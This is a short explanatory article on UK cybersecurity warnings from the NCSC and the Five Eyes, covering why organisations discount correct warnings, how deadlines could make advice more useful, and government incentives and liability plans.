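The NCSC's 2025 review led the law firm Slaughter and May to choose the title *Same warnings, same threats, bigger consequences*. In June 2026, after that spring's patch-wave alert, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months". The NCSC issued further warnings on 3 November, 24 November and 1 December.

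Organisations may start ignoring warnings even if they are all correct. Suppose a new kind of attack doubles the yearly chance of a serious intrusion from 2% to 4%. Of the organisations that ignore the warning, 96% will still have no serious intrusion that year. Many of them will conclude that the danger was exaggerated, since they can't detect the increase from their own experience.

A warning is more useful if it states what has changed, what to do and the deadline for doing it. Haigh's advice partly does this, because a company can check the date on its risk analysis in a minute. The advice would be more useful with separate deadlines for quick and slow steps, such as disconnecting exposed systems by January and replacing legacy equipment by a stated date in 2027.

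Money and legal duties can also lead organisations to act when warnings don't. The UK government is offering small businesses 75% off a new certification in basic cybersecurity, and plans to consult on whether technology companies should be liable for breaches that insecure products cause. The further protections it has announced against AI threats are less definite. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, told ITPro that they came with no timetable, no new regulatory power and no obligation on AI developers.
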